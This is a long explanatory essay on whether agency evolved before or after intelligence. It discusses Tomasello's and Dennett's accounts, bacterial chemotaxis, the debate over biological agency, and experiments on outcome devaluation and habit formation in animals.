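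Only humans have the final type, in which feedback loops can run between people. When two people agree to do something together, each monitors the other and accepts the other's right to complain. emptywheel's *Socially Normative Agency* describes Tomasello's proposed history. Our ancestors were hunting together by about a million years ago, perhaps after first scavenging carcasses in teams, and they depended on hunting together by about 400,000 years ago. People who cooperated badly or took too much lost partners and went hungry. From about 150,000 years ago, competition between larger cultural groups extended the same kind of control to whole communities, through norms that everyone enforced.

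The evidence mostly contrasts children with chimpanzees. Three-year-olds who have worked together for a reward nearly always split it evenly. They protest if a partner stops working or grabs everything, and they rarely share with a child who didn't help. Chimpanzees that have killed a monkey take as much meat as they can, and they don't distinguish between those that joined the hunt and those that didn't. This is evidence that the two species differ today, but it is little evidence of when the difference arose.

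Children go through a similar series of stages, and Tomasello (2024), in *Agency and Cognitive Development*, argues that the architectures that evolved in our ancestors help explain when children learn what they do. But children's development doesn't independently confirm the evolutionary order, because in his timetable infants start to plan and to take part in joint activities at the same age, between 9 and 12 months, although he thinks these abilities evolved well over 100 million years apart.

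Tomasello describes the change from each of his four types to the next as gradual, although the division into types might suggest leaps. In a later article, *How to make artificial agents more like natural agents* (2025), he calls the architectures "qualitatively distinct". These statements are compatible, since a long series of small changes can end in a new kind of organisation.

### Dennett's tower

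Dennett proposed a similar sequence in *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), sorting creatures by how they find out what works. Darwinian creatures are born with their responses fixed. If the responses are bad, the creature dies, and improvement shows up only in later generations. Next come Skinnerian creatures, which learn from reward, and then Popperian creatures, which test actions in an inner model before trying them. Gregorian creatures, named after the psychologist Richard Gregory, improve their inner models with tools they get from their culture, including words.

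Planning therefore comes after selection and conditioning. This order is partly logical, since a creature needs an inherited or learned model before it can test anything in it. Each group is also a subset of the one before, so a Popperian creature still has instincts and learns from reward.

The tower itself has no dates, though. In *Kinds of Minds* (1996), Dennett credited mammals, birds, reptiles, amphibians, fish and even many invertebrates with using information about the world to sort through their options before acting. By this undemanding standard, Popperian creatures could be about as old as complex animals. Tomasello's executive tier is a more demanding version of the same idea, which explains most of the difference between their dates.

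### Do people learn to pursue goals from each other?

The view that dates agency latest takes Dennett's point about culture much further. It holds that our ancestors evolved a powerful ability to learn, and that the coherent pursuit of distant goals came later, mainly from social life. "Agency" here means something strong, such as keeping to a goal for years and choosing actions to serve it.

The argument begins with a problem about learning. A 25-year-old who starts paying into a pension won't benefit for about 40 years, so she can't have learned from her own rewards that it works. She probably saves because her parents told her that sensible people do, or because her employer signed her up, rather than because she imagined her old age and calculated what she would need. If so, an observer who explained her saving by a 40-year plan would predict it correctly but be wrong about its cause.

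Approval is immediate, so people can learn from it to do things whose practical benefits are decades away. And because people can come to approve of almost anything, approval can shape a much wider range of behaviour than food and pain can. Practices that happen to serve long-term goals then spread through cultural selection, because people imitate those who are successful. After many generations, a child grows up with ready-made routines for getting an education or running a business. Following them makes her look like a planner, even if she has planned very little.

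Selection among customs can produce behaviour that serves a distant goal extremely well without anyone having to understand how. The preparation of cassava is an example. Many varieties of this root contain compounds that release cyanide. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how people in the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the solids for two days before baking them. Skipping some of the steps would save hours and still remove the bitter taste, and the harm from the remaining poison might take years to appear. One person is very unlikely to have worked out the procedure by anticipating all this.

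It doesn't follow that most long-term human behaviour is like this. Someone whose pension fund collapses may sell the house, move in with a sister and go back to work, and she is unlikely to have a ready-made routine for that exact combination. She might be combining several smaller routines, but working out which combination will get her what she wants is planning by any ordinary standard. The social account also assumes that people want approval and adjust what they do to get it, so it can't explain where goal-directed behaviour came from.

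Two experiments on great apes and children give mixed evidence on whether people learn to examine their decisions from others. In one, apes formed a belief about which of two rewards was larger, then saw evidence against it and rechecked before choosing. Five-year-old children did the same, but three-year-olds didn't. In the other, a partner contradicted the participant by choosing the opposite location for a hidden reward. The apes ignored this, while even the three-year-olds rechecked. So children respond to disagreement at a younger age than they respond to contrary evidence, which fits the idea that they learn this ability from others. But the apes rechecked without a partner disagreeing with them, which suggests that the ability doesn't depend on human culture.

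Orangutans are also a problem for the social account. Adult males live mostly alone, yet in 2013 Carel van Schaik and colleagues reported that males in Sumatra gave long calls in the evening roughly in the direction they would travel the next day. A day is far shorter than 40 years, and young orangutans learn a great deal from their mothers, but the finding still makes it harder to believe that looking ahead started with human approval. *Was the Watchmaker Blind?* objects more broadly that it is implausible for goal-directedness to have appeared suddenly with the first humans. However, it counts any organism as goal-directed if it can anticipate what others will do and act on that. A defender of the social account can accept this, because their claim is about goals that organize a life over years, and there is much less evidence of such goals in other species.

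### Can lizards and squirrels stand in for ancestors?

Tomasello's dates depend on treating living animals as models of extinct ones. Comparing living species is a standard way to study behaviour that leaves no fossils, so Waber's reader review, *An Interesting Tour through Animal Decision Making*, is too harsh when it says the book offers "literally zero supporting evidence" for how its types of agency evolved. But the method works much better for some of the four types than for others.

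Comparing living species to estimate when an ability evolved works best for apes. *Evolutionary foundations of social identity* explains that if all living great apes share an ability, they more likely inherited it from a common ancestor than evolved it separately several times in a fairly short period. But even for apes, the estimated date could be too late. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in nonhuman primates*, report a consensus that some macaques, as well as great apes, can monitor their own thinking. The ancestors of macaques and apes separated at least 25 million years ago, well before the first great apes, so either the extra tier is older than Tomasello thinks or it evolved more than once.

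The lizard is a much weaker model because mammals didn't descend from lizards. Both descend from animals that lived about 320 million years ago, and both lineages have been evolving since. If lizards can't compare options, the common ancestor could have lacked the ability, or the lizard lineage could have lost it or never had much use for it. Squirrels are also an imperfect model of early mammals, since the first mammals lived about 200 million years ago and the oldest known squirrel fossils are less than 40 million years old.

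Choosing a crow instead of a lizard as the model reptile would lead to a very different reconstruction of how agency evolved. Birds descend from reptiles, and Tomasello accepts that crows and parrots almost certainly have executive control like that of mammals. He presumes that it evolved in parallel and leaves the subject to others. But if the common ancestor of birds and mammals already had a simple version, this kind of agency would be more than 100 million years older than he says.

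Tomasello assigns goal-directed agency to the first vertebrates, which were fish, but he uses lizards to represent the first vertebrates on land, which came about 150 million years later. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* objects that there is no reason to start with reptiles, because many fish and invertebrates also behave in sophisticated ways. Archerfish, for example, knock insects off branches with a jet of water and turn toward where the prey will land before it gets there. The paper's deeper objection is that psychological agency always depends on a living body that is already active on its own. Tomasello deliberately excludes the processes by which a body maintains itself and counts only outward behaviour, so his late date for the first agents depends partly on what he chose to count.

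### Which came first in Tomasello's own account?

Insects may not be the clear example of complex behaviour without agency that the late-arrival claim needs. Tomasello allows that even ants, spiders and bees make some decisions, though few and under tight constraints, and bees may be more capable than that. In 2017 Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bumblebees to roll a ball to a target for sugar water. Other bees watched a trained bee move the farthest of three balls. When their turn came, they usually moved the nearest ball, even if it was a different colour. They had apparently learned what result to produce and found an easier way to produce it, although a general attraction to balls and targets might explain some of this.

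Octopuses are further still from the line that leads to humans. Some carry halves of coconut shells across the sea floor and later shelter inside them. The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates was probably a small worm-like animal that lived more than 550 million years ago. If octopuses are agents, either that animal was one too or agency evolved at least twice. Both possibilities are compatible with Tomasello's four types, because he traces only the path to humans. For the same reason, his dates aren't dates for agency in general.

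He never identifies a stage on that path when animals were clever but not agents. His example of a non-agent is a worm with very simple behaviour, and his first agents are early vertebrates, whose descendants later became much more intelligent. He calls agency an ancient form of organisation that is typical of the great majority of living animal species. So agency in his weakest sense came late in the history of life, but before most of the intelligence in our own line of descent. A series of more complex forms of agency followed, built on simpler ones.

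The claim that agency came late is stronger if agency requires planning. If Tomasello is roughly right about mammals, their ancestors could already hunt, learn and correct their course before any of them could compare possible actions. That is a fair degree of adaptive intelligence, though perhaps not the complex kind the claim is about. The social account fits the claim more closely, because apes and early humans were clearly intelligent before any culture was rich enough to give people lifelong goals. But this fit depends on restricting the word "agency" to something that many people manage only some of the time.

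## Did agency come first, with intelligence built on it?

Tomasello leaves bacteria and worms out of his account because their behaviour seems too mechanical to count as pursuing goals. Defenders of the early-origin claim think he starts billions of years too late. The stronger form of their claim is that organisms first acted on their own behalf and intelligence evolved because it helped them do so, which reverses the order people commonly assume. This claim concerns minimal agency, the kind some scholars attribute to single cells.

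In *Agency in Humans and AI*, a University of Michigan working paper (2025, updated July 2026), Chai and Railton make a version of the stronger claim. They reason that even the earliest agents must have been able to get what they needed to survive and reproduce, or they would have left no descendants. Acting also gives an organism feedback, because the result can differ from what it expected. Agents that could use this feedback solved more kinds of problems in more kinds of surroundings, and Chai and Railton call this flexible problem-solving "intelligence".

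They describe agency as a profile of seven capacities, each of which comes in degrees:

- representing the surroundings, one's own state and the available behaviours
- having goals
- assigning expected values to behaviours
- choosing between behaviours
- planning and monitoring oneself
- learning from unexpected results
- doing all this without outside control

A sponge larva has only a precursor of a nervous system and can't plan, but it swims toward light, avoids threats and finds a place to settle on a reef.

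This story is plausible, but the argument for it is weaker than it looks. A cell that did everything by fixed chemical reactions would also have had to feed and reproduce, so the need to survive doesn't show that the first organisms were agents. Most people would also count several of the seven capacities, such as planning and learning, as intelligence. Chai and Railton themselves say that intelligence could emerge only if the agency needed to sustain it evolved alongside it. So their position is that very simple agents came first, and more capable agency and intelligence then developed together.

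Kevin Mitchell, a neuroscientist at Trinity College Dublin, tells a similar story in his book *Free Agents* (2023), which runs from the origin of life through bacteria and early nervous systems to human self-control. In Quanta Magazine's *Is Life Just Different?* (2026), he describes agency as the capacity to act in the world for one's own reasons, and says he thinks all living organisms can be genuine causes of what they do. He is wary of definitions that sort everything into agents and non-agents, because he doesn't think agency is all-or-nothing.

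A new behaviour can come first and lead to the evolution of traits that support it, a process biologists call behavioural drive. If some animals start eating a new plant, for example, selection then favours descendants that digest it better. Similarly, once cells moved about in search of food, selection could favour better sensors and, much later, brains. Sea squirts fit this idea. Their larvae swim and have a simple brain and nerve cord, but they break down most of both after attaching to a rock. This suggests that guiding movement is a major function of nervous systems, though it doesn't show that the earliest movements were made by agents.

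Pezzulo and Levin (2026), in *Bootstrapping Life-Inspired Machine Intelligence*, go further and find intelligence in cells. They define it as having a fixed goal and variable means of achieving it, where a goal can be as simple as a setpoint. In newts, for example, a cross-section of a kidney tubule normally contains eight to ten cells. If experimenters make the cells much larger, fewer of them form the same tube, and the largest cells each bend around to form it alone. On this definition, intelligence can't come before goals, because it is a way of pursuing them. But the definition also makes intelligence far older than nervous systems, so it gives little support to the idea that agency existed for a long time without intelligence.

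### How a bacterium finds food

The usual test case is chemotaxis (movement in response to chemicals) in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. Biologists understand it about as well as they understand any behaviour.

An *E. coli* cell is about two micrometres long and swims by rotating several thin filaments. When the filaments' motors all turn anticlockwise, the filaments form a bundle that pushes the cell forward, and biologists call this a run. When some motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell tumbles and ends up pointing in a new direction. In 1972 Howard Berg and Douglas Brown followed individual cells with a tracking microscope. With no gradient, runs lasted 0.86 seconds on average and tumbles 0.14 seconds. At about 14 micrometres a second, an average run covers 12 micrometres, or six body lengths.

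The cell can keep swimming for longer when conditions are improving, though it can't steer toward food. Suppose it swam only straight up or straight down a gradient at 14 micrometres per second, with uphill runs of 1.2 seconds and downhill runs of 0.9. Each pair of runs would take it 0.3 × 14 = 4.2 micrometres uphill. The pair would last about 2.4 seconds, including two tumbles, so the cell would gain nearly its own length every second.

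This requires some way to detect improvement. Also in 1972, Robert Macnab and Daniel Koshland showed that bacteria compare concentrations over time rather than between their two ends. They rapidly mixed *Salmonella*, a close relative of *E. coli*, into a solution with a different concentration of an attractant, so that the concentration changed everywhere at once. The cells temporarily tumbled more after a fall in concentration and hardly at all after a rise, even though there was no gradient to follow.

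The comparison works like this:

1. Thousands of receptor proteins, mostly clustered at the ends of the cell, bind chemicals from outside. Different types of receptor bind different chemicals.
2. The receptors control an enzyme called CheA. When CheA is active, it attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY, which drifts to the motors and makes them turn clockwise. An attractant that binds to the receptors makes CheA less active, so the cell tumbles less. This takes a fraction of a second.
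3. A second enzyme steadily attaches methyl groups to the receptors, which makes CheA more active again. A third enzyme removes methyl groups, and it works faster when CheA is active. After an attractant has quietened CheA, methyl groups therefore build up until its activity is back to normal.

Because the methyl groups change more slowly than the binding, they serve as a record of the recent past. A toy version with invented numbers makes this clearer. Let *c* be the concentration outside and *m* the level of methylation, and let

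CheA activity = 5 + *m* − *c*

A cell that has settled at a concentration of 2 has a methylation level *m* of 2 and an activity of 5, which gives the normal rate of tumbling. If it swims to where the concentration is 4, its activity drops to 5 + 2 − 4 = 3 and it keeps running. Methylation then climbs to 4, which restores the activity to 5. If the cell now returns to its starting point, its activity rises to 5 + 4 − 2 = 7, and it tumbles more until methylation falls back to 2.

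In 1986 Jeffrey Segall, Steven Block and Berg measured how long this memory lasts by giving cells very brief pulses of chemicals. They found that a cell in effect compares the past second with the three seconds before it. A much longer memory would be of little use, because collisions with water molecules turn a swimming cell about 90 degrees off course in ten seconds. Older information would mostly be about a direction the cell is no longer swimming in.

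### What is the bacterium's goal?

The circuit restores the normal activity of CheA. It doesn't store a target level of food, although it is natural to say that the cell's goal is to reach more food. Once cells have adapted to aspartate, one of their main attractants, they tumble at about the same rate whether there is a lot of it or a little. In this respect a thermostat has a more explicit goal than a bacterium, since it has a setting for the temperature of the room.

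The circuit mostly doesn't detect whether the cell is being nourished either. In 1969 Julius Adler reported that mutant bacteria unable to use the sugar galactose still swam toward it. *The Deliberation Model of Organismic Agency* reports more generally that how strongly a compound attracts bacteria is only loosely related to how much it helps them grow.

One could look for the goal in the whole cell instead. In *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, Hamidi and Deacon (2026) say that an organism's terminal goal is to persist long enough to replicate. On this view, chemotaxis is an instrumental goal, as is keeping acidity and temperature within safe limits. This is a sensible way to organise what the cell does, but an observer could equally say that the cell's goal is more aspartate, or normal CheA activity, because its movements would look the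 same.

In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed criteria for agency that rely less on guessing at goals. Under these criteria, an agent must be an individual, have its own norms and play an active part in shaping its exchange with the environment.

| Criterion | *E. coli* | Thermostat |
|---|---|---|
| Individuality: the system's own activity sets it apart from its surroundings | The cell builds and repairs its own membrane, along with the enzymes that do the building. | A factory made it. Whether the boiler counts as part of it depends on who is describing it. |
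| Norms of its own: things can go well or badly for the system itself | Without enough food, the cell starves. | The owner chose 20°C. A setting of 5°C would do the thermostat no harm. |
| An active part in the exchange | The cell uses its own energy to swim, which changes what it encounters. | It switches the heating on and off, which changes the temperature it senses. |

The thermostat clearly fails on individuality and norms, although it arguably plays an active part. The bacterium seems to meet all three criteria, but the case for norms is less simple than the table suggests. Starving is bad for the cell, but that norm guides its swimming only if the swimming depends on how well the cell is doing. A mutant that swims toward a sugar it can't use isn't responding to its own nourishment. *E. coli* meets the norm criterion more clearly when it follows oxygen. One of its receptors, Aer, responds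 to changes in the cell's own energy production, so the cell tends to move to where its metabolism runs well. By a strict reading of the criteria, then, the bacterium acts as an agent when it follows oxygen but perhaps not when it follows aspartate.

The criteria also don't establish when the first agent appeared. The earliest cells may have maintained themselves without regulating their exchanges with the environment. Modern *E. coli* has had as long to evolve as we have, so we can infer little from its receptors and enzymes about how early such regulation appeared.

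### Does natural selection already explain it?

DiFrisco and Gawne (2025), in *Biological agency*, argue that the idea of agency adds nothing to biology. Natural selection explains why *E. coli* has its circuit, and chemistry explains how the circuit works. In an organism without a complex nervous system, they think, being directed toward a goal is just being adapted to bring about something that helped its ancestors reproduce. If agency is more than this, its defenders should be able to show that it leads to different goals and predictions than selection does.

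Organisms sometimes appear to pursue goals that conflict with their reproductive success. Some insects lay their eggs on car bonnets or panes of glass, apparently mistaking them for water. DiFrisco and Gawne reply that selection still explains the behaviour, because the cues that now mislead the insects used to be reliable signs of water.

They also think that goals can't be inferred from behaviour alone. If a goal were whatever state a system reliably reaches despite disturbances, death would be a goal of every multicellular organism. Judging by what seems good for the organism doesn't work either. Male antechinuses, which are small marsupials, mate so frantically that they bleed internally and die shortly after the breeding season, whereas males kept away from females live longer. To find out whether the frenzy is adaptive, biologists have to count offspring, so they still rely on natural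 selection to identify the goal.

They complain that it is hard to test whether the organism as a whole causes its behaviour. An experimenter can remove a receptor or block an enzyme and see what changes, but can't alter the whole organism while leaving all its parts alone. Saying that a wound heals because the animal has the goal of healing also doesn't predict when healing will fail, as it does in some tumours, whereas studying the signalling molecules might.

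In their view, describing behavior as a choice doesn't establish agency either. *E. coli* can switch from digesting glucose to digesting lactose, and some biologists call this a decision. But certain chemical mixtures and heated fluids also switch between stable patterns depending on conditions, so if switching were enough for agency, these mixtures and fluids would be agents too.

They then object to the idea that bacteria have the same agency as humans, only less of it. Flight in birds evolved gradually, but it would be absurd to say that their wingless dinosaur ancestors could fly to a lesser degree. This is a good point against inferring early agency from gradual evolution, because a complex ability can develop by small steps from something that isn't a weak version of it.

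DiFrisco and Gawne accept that humans have agency, and that other animals with complex brains, such as primates, may have it too. Their view implies that agency evolved late, but they don't argue that complex adaptive intelligence came before it.

### What do defenders of biological agency reply?

The philosopher Denis Walsh, who has written on agency with the biologists Sonia Sultan and Armin Moczek, thinks studying mechanisms leaves something out. Ball explains in his survey that Walsh contrasts theories of objects, whose behaviour follows from laws external to them, with theories of agents, whose actions result from pursuing their own purposes. Walsh and his colleagues also point out that parts of an organism do different things in different contexts, so explaining what a part is doing requires referring to the whole system.

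DiFrisco and Gawne answered the point about context by including more of the context in the mechanism. The type of cell a stem cell becomes depends on signals from the surrounding tissue, and biologists study those signals in the usual way. DiFrisco and Gawne seem to be right. The effect of aspartate on *E. coli* depends on what the cell encountered a few seconds earlier, and methylation explains why without reference to the cell's purposes.

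Sultan told Quanta Magazine that her critics misunderstood the proposal. She says that agency in her sense is the physical outcome of natural processes and involves no conscious desire or intention. She also considers the claim that agency is widespread a testable hypothesis. However, she, Walsh and Moczek define agency as a system's capacity to take part in its own persistence, maintenance and function by regulating itself in response to conditions. It is hard to think of a living organism that lacks this capacity, so it is hard to see what could refute the hypothesis.

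Ball gives the most detailed direct response in *A response to 'Biological agency'*. He thinks DiFrisco and Gawne have made a category error by treating agency as a rival explanation, when it is one of the things to be explained. Photosynthesis is a real process even though it consists entirely of molecular events. Selection gave animals eyes, but nobody could explain vision without optics and neuroscience. Similarly, he says, evolution gave organisms goals, but biologists still have to find out how organisms pursue them. Selection explains why hares flee from foxes, but it doesn't predict whether a particular hare will turn left or right. That depends on things like the terrain, how tired the hare is and how close the fox is.

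Ball is right that a trait produced by selection is still real. His defence is also more modest than some earlier ones, since he agrees that agency has mechanisms and that some of its advocates have treated it as an all-purpose explanation. But biologists can measure photosynthesis in a leaf and block it with a herbicide, and they have nothing comparable for agency in a bacterium. Even according to Quanta Magazine's fairly sympathetic essay, no proper theory of agency exists yet. Henry Potter, who works with Mitchell, suggests that the best way forward is to develop measures of different dimensions of agency. Fulda sets a higher standard in *Naturalizing Biological Agency*, that agency should be indispensable to some explanations. Ball's examples don't meet it, since he could ask all his questions about the hare without using the word "agency".

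Hamidi and Deacon raise a different problem for explanations that rely on selection. Selection can't begin until there are things that replicate with variation, so the origin of those things needs a separate explanation. If some self-maintaining chemistry existed before selection did, selection didn't produce it. The early-origin claim places the first agents in this same period. But the argument applies only to a very minimal kind of agency. The chemotaxis circuit needs several proteins that fit each other closely, and almost certainly evolved by selection long after replication began.

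*The Deliberation Model* is an unusual defence of agency because it accepts much of the criticism. If selection has already determined how an organism will respond, the organism is no more the cause of its behaviour than a robot lawnmower is. Agency arises when selection has not determined the response. A gazelle feeding as a lion approaches has inherited tendencies to feed and to flee, but it may not have inherited a rule for exactly when to switch. *E. coli* can also face conflicting signals, since it has receptors for both repellents and attractants, and it sometimes pauses when the signals compete. Whether this is agency would depend on whether evolution has also fixed the balance between the receptors.

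That is partly an empirical question. Researchers could give the same conflicting signals to genetically identical cells and see whether they respond differently. Different responses alone wouldn't be enough, though. They could result from chance differences in how many copies of each protein the cells contain, and it would be odd to count that as deliberation.

### Goals without agency, and agency only in animals

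Some scholars accept that goal-directedness is widespread but think agency is less so. Babcock and McShea, in *Agency as Internal Control*, treat agents as a subset of goal-directed systems. They call a system goal-directed if it returns to its course after a disturbance and can find that course from different starting points. They think the guidance usually comes from something larger that surrounds the system. Dung beetles, for example, use polarised light in the sky to keep a straight path away from a dung pile, and get lost if researchers fit them with shields that block their view of the sky. Even a rock falling down a well is minimally goal-directed on this account, because gravity directs it to the bottom.

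A system is an agent if what guides it is inside it. A swimmer caught in a rip current and a swimmer getting away from noisy children both move away from the shore, but only the second is directed by her own wants. A rock controls no part of itself, whereas *E. coli* controls the filaments that propel it, so Babcock and McShea consider the bacterium at least somewhat agential. A system's degree of agency depends on how many levels of control it contains and how deeply they are nested.

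This avoids calling rocks agents, but it gives them goals, which many people would see as a reason to doubt the view. It also makes chemotaxis a mixed case, because the cell's machinery is internal but the information about where to go comes from a gradient outside. On this view, agency is very old and has increased gradually as organisms became more complex.

In *What Animals Can Do* (2024), Read and Szokolszky attribute agency only to animals. The kind of agency that interests them is the ability to initiate actions, which they think requires perceiving the surroundings. They regard a plant's turning toward light as part of its metabolism, which it can't refrain from in the way an animal can refrain from acting. This would date agency to the first animals, late in the history of life but before most of what people call intelligence.

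Read and Szokolszky mention earlier work that analysed *E. coli* as perceiving chemical gradients, and they leave open whether an organism needs more than one cell to perceive and act. They also take no position on whether other kinds of agency exist elsewhere in nature. Someone who thinks bacteria have minimal agency could therefore accept most of what they say.

### Is the disagreement about facts?

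The disagreement about bacteria is mostly about definitions. Mitchell, Tomasello, and DiFrisco and Gawne could all accept the same account of methylation and tumbling and still disagree about whether the cell is an agent. Agency is probably almost as old as life if minimal agency is enough, but if agency requires comparing the expected results of actions, chemotaxis doesn't show that bacteria have it. These statements are compatible, so much of the apparent conflict between the early-origin and late-arrival claims disappears once each side defines agency.

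Evidence could count for or against the claim that intelligence evolved to serve agency. Chai and Railton think the seven capacities they identify work together as a whole. If so, goals, learning and flexible choice should tend to occur together across species. If many species turned out to learn a great deal but showed no sign of having goals, it would be more plausible that intelligence can develop separately and that goals can be added later.

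Experiments could also show how far a single cell's behaviour depends on its own condition. Suppose researchers altered *E. coli* so that a mildly harmful chemical activated one of its attractant receptors. If the cell regulated its swimming by how well it was doing, it should come to avoid the chemical. The circuit described above would, on its own, keep the cell swimming toward it, because methylation can cancel a response but can't reverse it. Another process in the cell, such as the one that tracks energy production, might correct this, and that would be evidence for a stronger kind of agency than the circuit alone provides. Adler's mutants kept heading for a sugar that did them no good, which suggests that cells make no such correction for many chemicals.

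The claim that agency evolved late needs a different kind of evidence, namely a lineage in which complex, flexible behaviour came before the ability to act on the value of an outcome. Bacteria can't provide it because their behaviour isn't complex enough. Animals might, since experimenters can test for this ability by making a food unappealing and seeing whether the animal still works for it.

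## Which animals pass experimental tests of goal-directed action?

Chicks seem to want the food they walk toward, but they may not know how their movements affect whether they reach it. In 1986 the psychologist Wayne Hershberger put chicks in a runway where a bowl of food moved in the same direction as the chick but twice as fast. If a chick walked 10 centimetres toward the bowl, the bowl moved 20 centimetres away, and the chick ended up 10 centimetres farther from it. If the chick walked away, the bowl caught up. The chicks could have eaten by walking away from the food, but they kept chasing it.

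Selection could have given chicks a tendency to approach food without any knowledge of what approaching achieves, because seeds stay where they are. *Macphail's Null Hypothesis of Vertebrate Intelligence* describes evidence that chicks with no relevant experience can get around a barrier, even though this means moving away from something they want. So chicks can move away from a goal when the obstacle is of a kind their ancestors often met, but they don't easily learn to do it when the arrangement is artificial, a difference that watching chicks in a farmyard would not reveal.

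In 1990 Dickinson and his fellow psychologist Cecilia Heyes framed the two criteria for goal-directed action in terms of belief and desire. The action must depend on the animal's knowledge of what the action leads to (the belief criterion) and on how much the animal currently wants that outcome (the desire criterion). Neither requires consciousness. Meeting both is a stronger kind of agency than the minimal kind some scholars attribute to bacteria, but a weaker kind than planning, since an animal could know what one action leads to without comparing it with others. *GOALIATH*, a theory of goal-directed behaviour, argues that even these criteria make slightly more theoretical assumptions than they need to, but most experimenters use them.

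Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that failed such a test. It had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and it pecked at the signal whenever it appeared. The experimenters then changed the rule so that a peck cancelled the food. The pigeon gradually stopped pecking, so food followed the signal again, and the pigeon went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and such cycles often continue indefinitely.

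The philosopher Colin Allen and the biologist Marc Bekoff had argued that Hershberger's chicks got food about 30% of the time, which might be enough to sustain a belief that approaching works. Heyes and Dickinson reply that this can't explain the pigeon's cycle, because the pecking returned after trials in which *not* pecking had worked. They also reject Allen and Bekoff's suggestion that experimenters should give more weight to an animal's evolutionary history. The better adapted an animal is, the more rational its behaviour will look in its natural surroundings, whether or not it has any goals. Experimenters therefore have to create situations in which a well-adapted response differs from a goal-directed one.

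### Outcome devaluation, step by step

The standard test of the desire criterion, outcome devaluation, checks whether an animal still works for a reward that has lost its value. Adams and Dickinson (1981), in *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, carried out the classic version with hungry rats:

1. The rats learned to press a lever for one type of food. They also received a second type of food that they didn't have to work for.
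2. Away from the lever, the experimenters made the rats ill after they ate one of the foods, so that they came to dislike it. For the experimental group this was the food they had earned by pressing, and for the control group it was the free food.
3. The rats got the lever back, but pressing it no longer produced anything.
4. The rats that had come to dislike the earned food pressed less than the control group.

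Both groups had been ill and had come to dislike a food, so sickness in general can't explain the difference. A later test confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong. The result was the same in a second experiment, where the rats received both foods alternately within each session, so the box was associated equally with each.

An example with invented numbers shows why the test has to take place without food. Suppose a pellet is worth 10 to a hungry rat and a press produces one 80% of the time, so pressing is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8. After the illness, a pellet is worth −5. A rat that combines its knowledge of the lever with the pellet's current value now rates pressing at 0.8 × −5 = −4 and has no reason to press. A rat with a habit has only a learned tendency to press, with strength 8. That tendency is unchanged because the rat hasn't pressed the lever since the pellets became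 unpleasant, but delivering pellets during the test could weaken it.

If pressing still produced pellets during the test, the habit would weaken too. Suppose each unpleasant pellet moves the tendency a fifth of the way toward −5. It would drop from 8 to 5.4 after one pellet and 3.3 after two, and the two rats would soon behave alike. Without food, pressing also declines as the rats learn that it no longer works, but this affects both groups, so the difference between them still shows what the rats had learned before the test.

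Satiety can devalue a food, as illness can. In *Goal-directed actions and habits in head-fixed mice*, mice that had learned to press for one flavour of a nutrition drink could drink either that flavour or another for 45 minutes before the test. After limited training, they pressed less if they had just drunk their fill of the flavour they had worked for. Each mouse took the test both ways, which controls for differences between individuals.

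Rats could produce these results without knowing that pressing caused anything. The sight of the lever might remind them of the food and excite them, but less so once the food had become disgusting. In 1996 Dickinson and colleagues addressed this by training rats to push a single pole to the left for one food and to the right for another. After one food lost its value, the rats pushed less in the direction that had earned it. They saw the same pole either way, so being reminded of food by the sight of it can't explain their choice of direction.

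### Contingency degradation

Knowledge of what an action does is harder to isolate. The usual method, contingency degradation, keeps rewarding the action but also gives the reward when the animal does nothing, as *The nucleus accumbens as a nexus between values and goals* explains. Psychologists often measure the contingency between an action and an outcome as

contingency = P(outcome | action) − P(outcome | no action)

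Suppose a rat has a 5% chance of a pellet in each second that it presses, and no chance otherwise. The contingency is 0.05 − 0 = 0.05. If the experimenter also delivers pellets in 5% of the seconds without a press, the contingency falls to 0.05 − 0.05 = 0. Pressing is still followed by a pellet as often as before, so a simple theory in which reward strengthens whatever came before it doesn't directly predict that the rat will stop. An animal that keeps track of how much pressing raises its chance of a pellet should stop, because pressing no longer raises it. Rats do press less in such experiments.

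However, free food could also reduce pressing by filling the rat up or by rewarding it for waiting at the food tray. Researchers can control for this by training the rat to perform two actions for two different rewards, then giving only one of the rewards for free. A rat that merely felt full should perform both actions less, whereas a rat that knew which reward each action earned should mainly give up the action whose reward was now free. *Thalamocortical and corticothalamic pathways differentially contribute to goal-directed behaviors in the rat* describes a design that runs both tests on the same rats. The rats learn to press a lever and push a tilting device for different foods, choose between the two actions after one food loses its value, and choose again after one action loses its connection to its food.

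The tests with the chicks' moving bowl and the pigeon's signal go further, because they make the contingency negative. The animal would do better by doing nothing, or by doing the opposite, so its failure to give up the action is more striking.

### Does practice turn goals into habits?

In 1982 Christopher Adams reported that rats could lose their sensitivity to devaluation. He let some rats press a lever for food 100 times and others 500 times, then made them dislike the food. In the test, the rats with less practice pressed less than their controls, as before, but those with more practice pressed about as much as theirs. The rats with more practice had apparently pressed for the food at first and later from habit.

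This became a textbook finding, and in 2011 *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cited a lengthy series of replications. Later results are much less tidy:

- In *On the interrelation between alcohol addiction–like behaviors in rats*, rats that worked for alcohol were still sensitive to devaluation after at least 100 sessions. Some individuals became less sensitive with training and others became more so. (Rats that have just been drinking might also press less for other reasons.)
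- In *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, rats were insensitive after 2 or 8 sessions and sensitive after 16. On the standard account, the rats with the least training should have been the most sensitive.
- In *Lever Insertion as a Salient Stimulus Promoting Insensitivity to Outcome Devaluation*, 13 rats were sensitive after one session and had lost the sensitivity after six. The lever slid into the box at the start of each trial, which seems to have acted as a strong trigger for pressing.
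- *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* reports five failed attempts to produce habits in people by giving them extra practice. Two of these used the task from a well-known 2009 experiment that had apparently succeeded.

Habits probably exist, since several of these experiments found insensitivity. But the amount of practice doesn't reliably predict insensitivity, and details such as a moving lever can matter more. So when we compare species, an animal's failure might be due to how the experimenters trained it. If researchers had tested rats only after six sessions with the moving lever, they might have concluded that rats don't act for goals.

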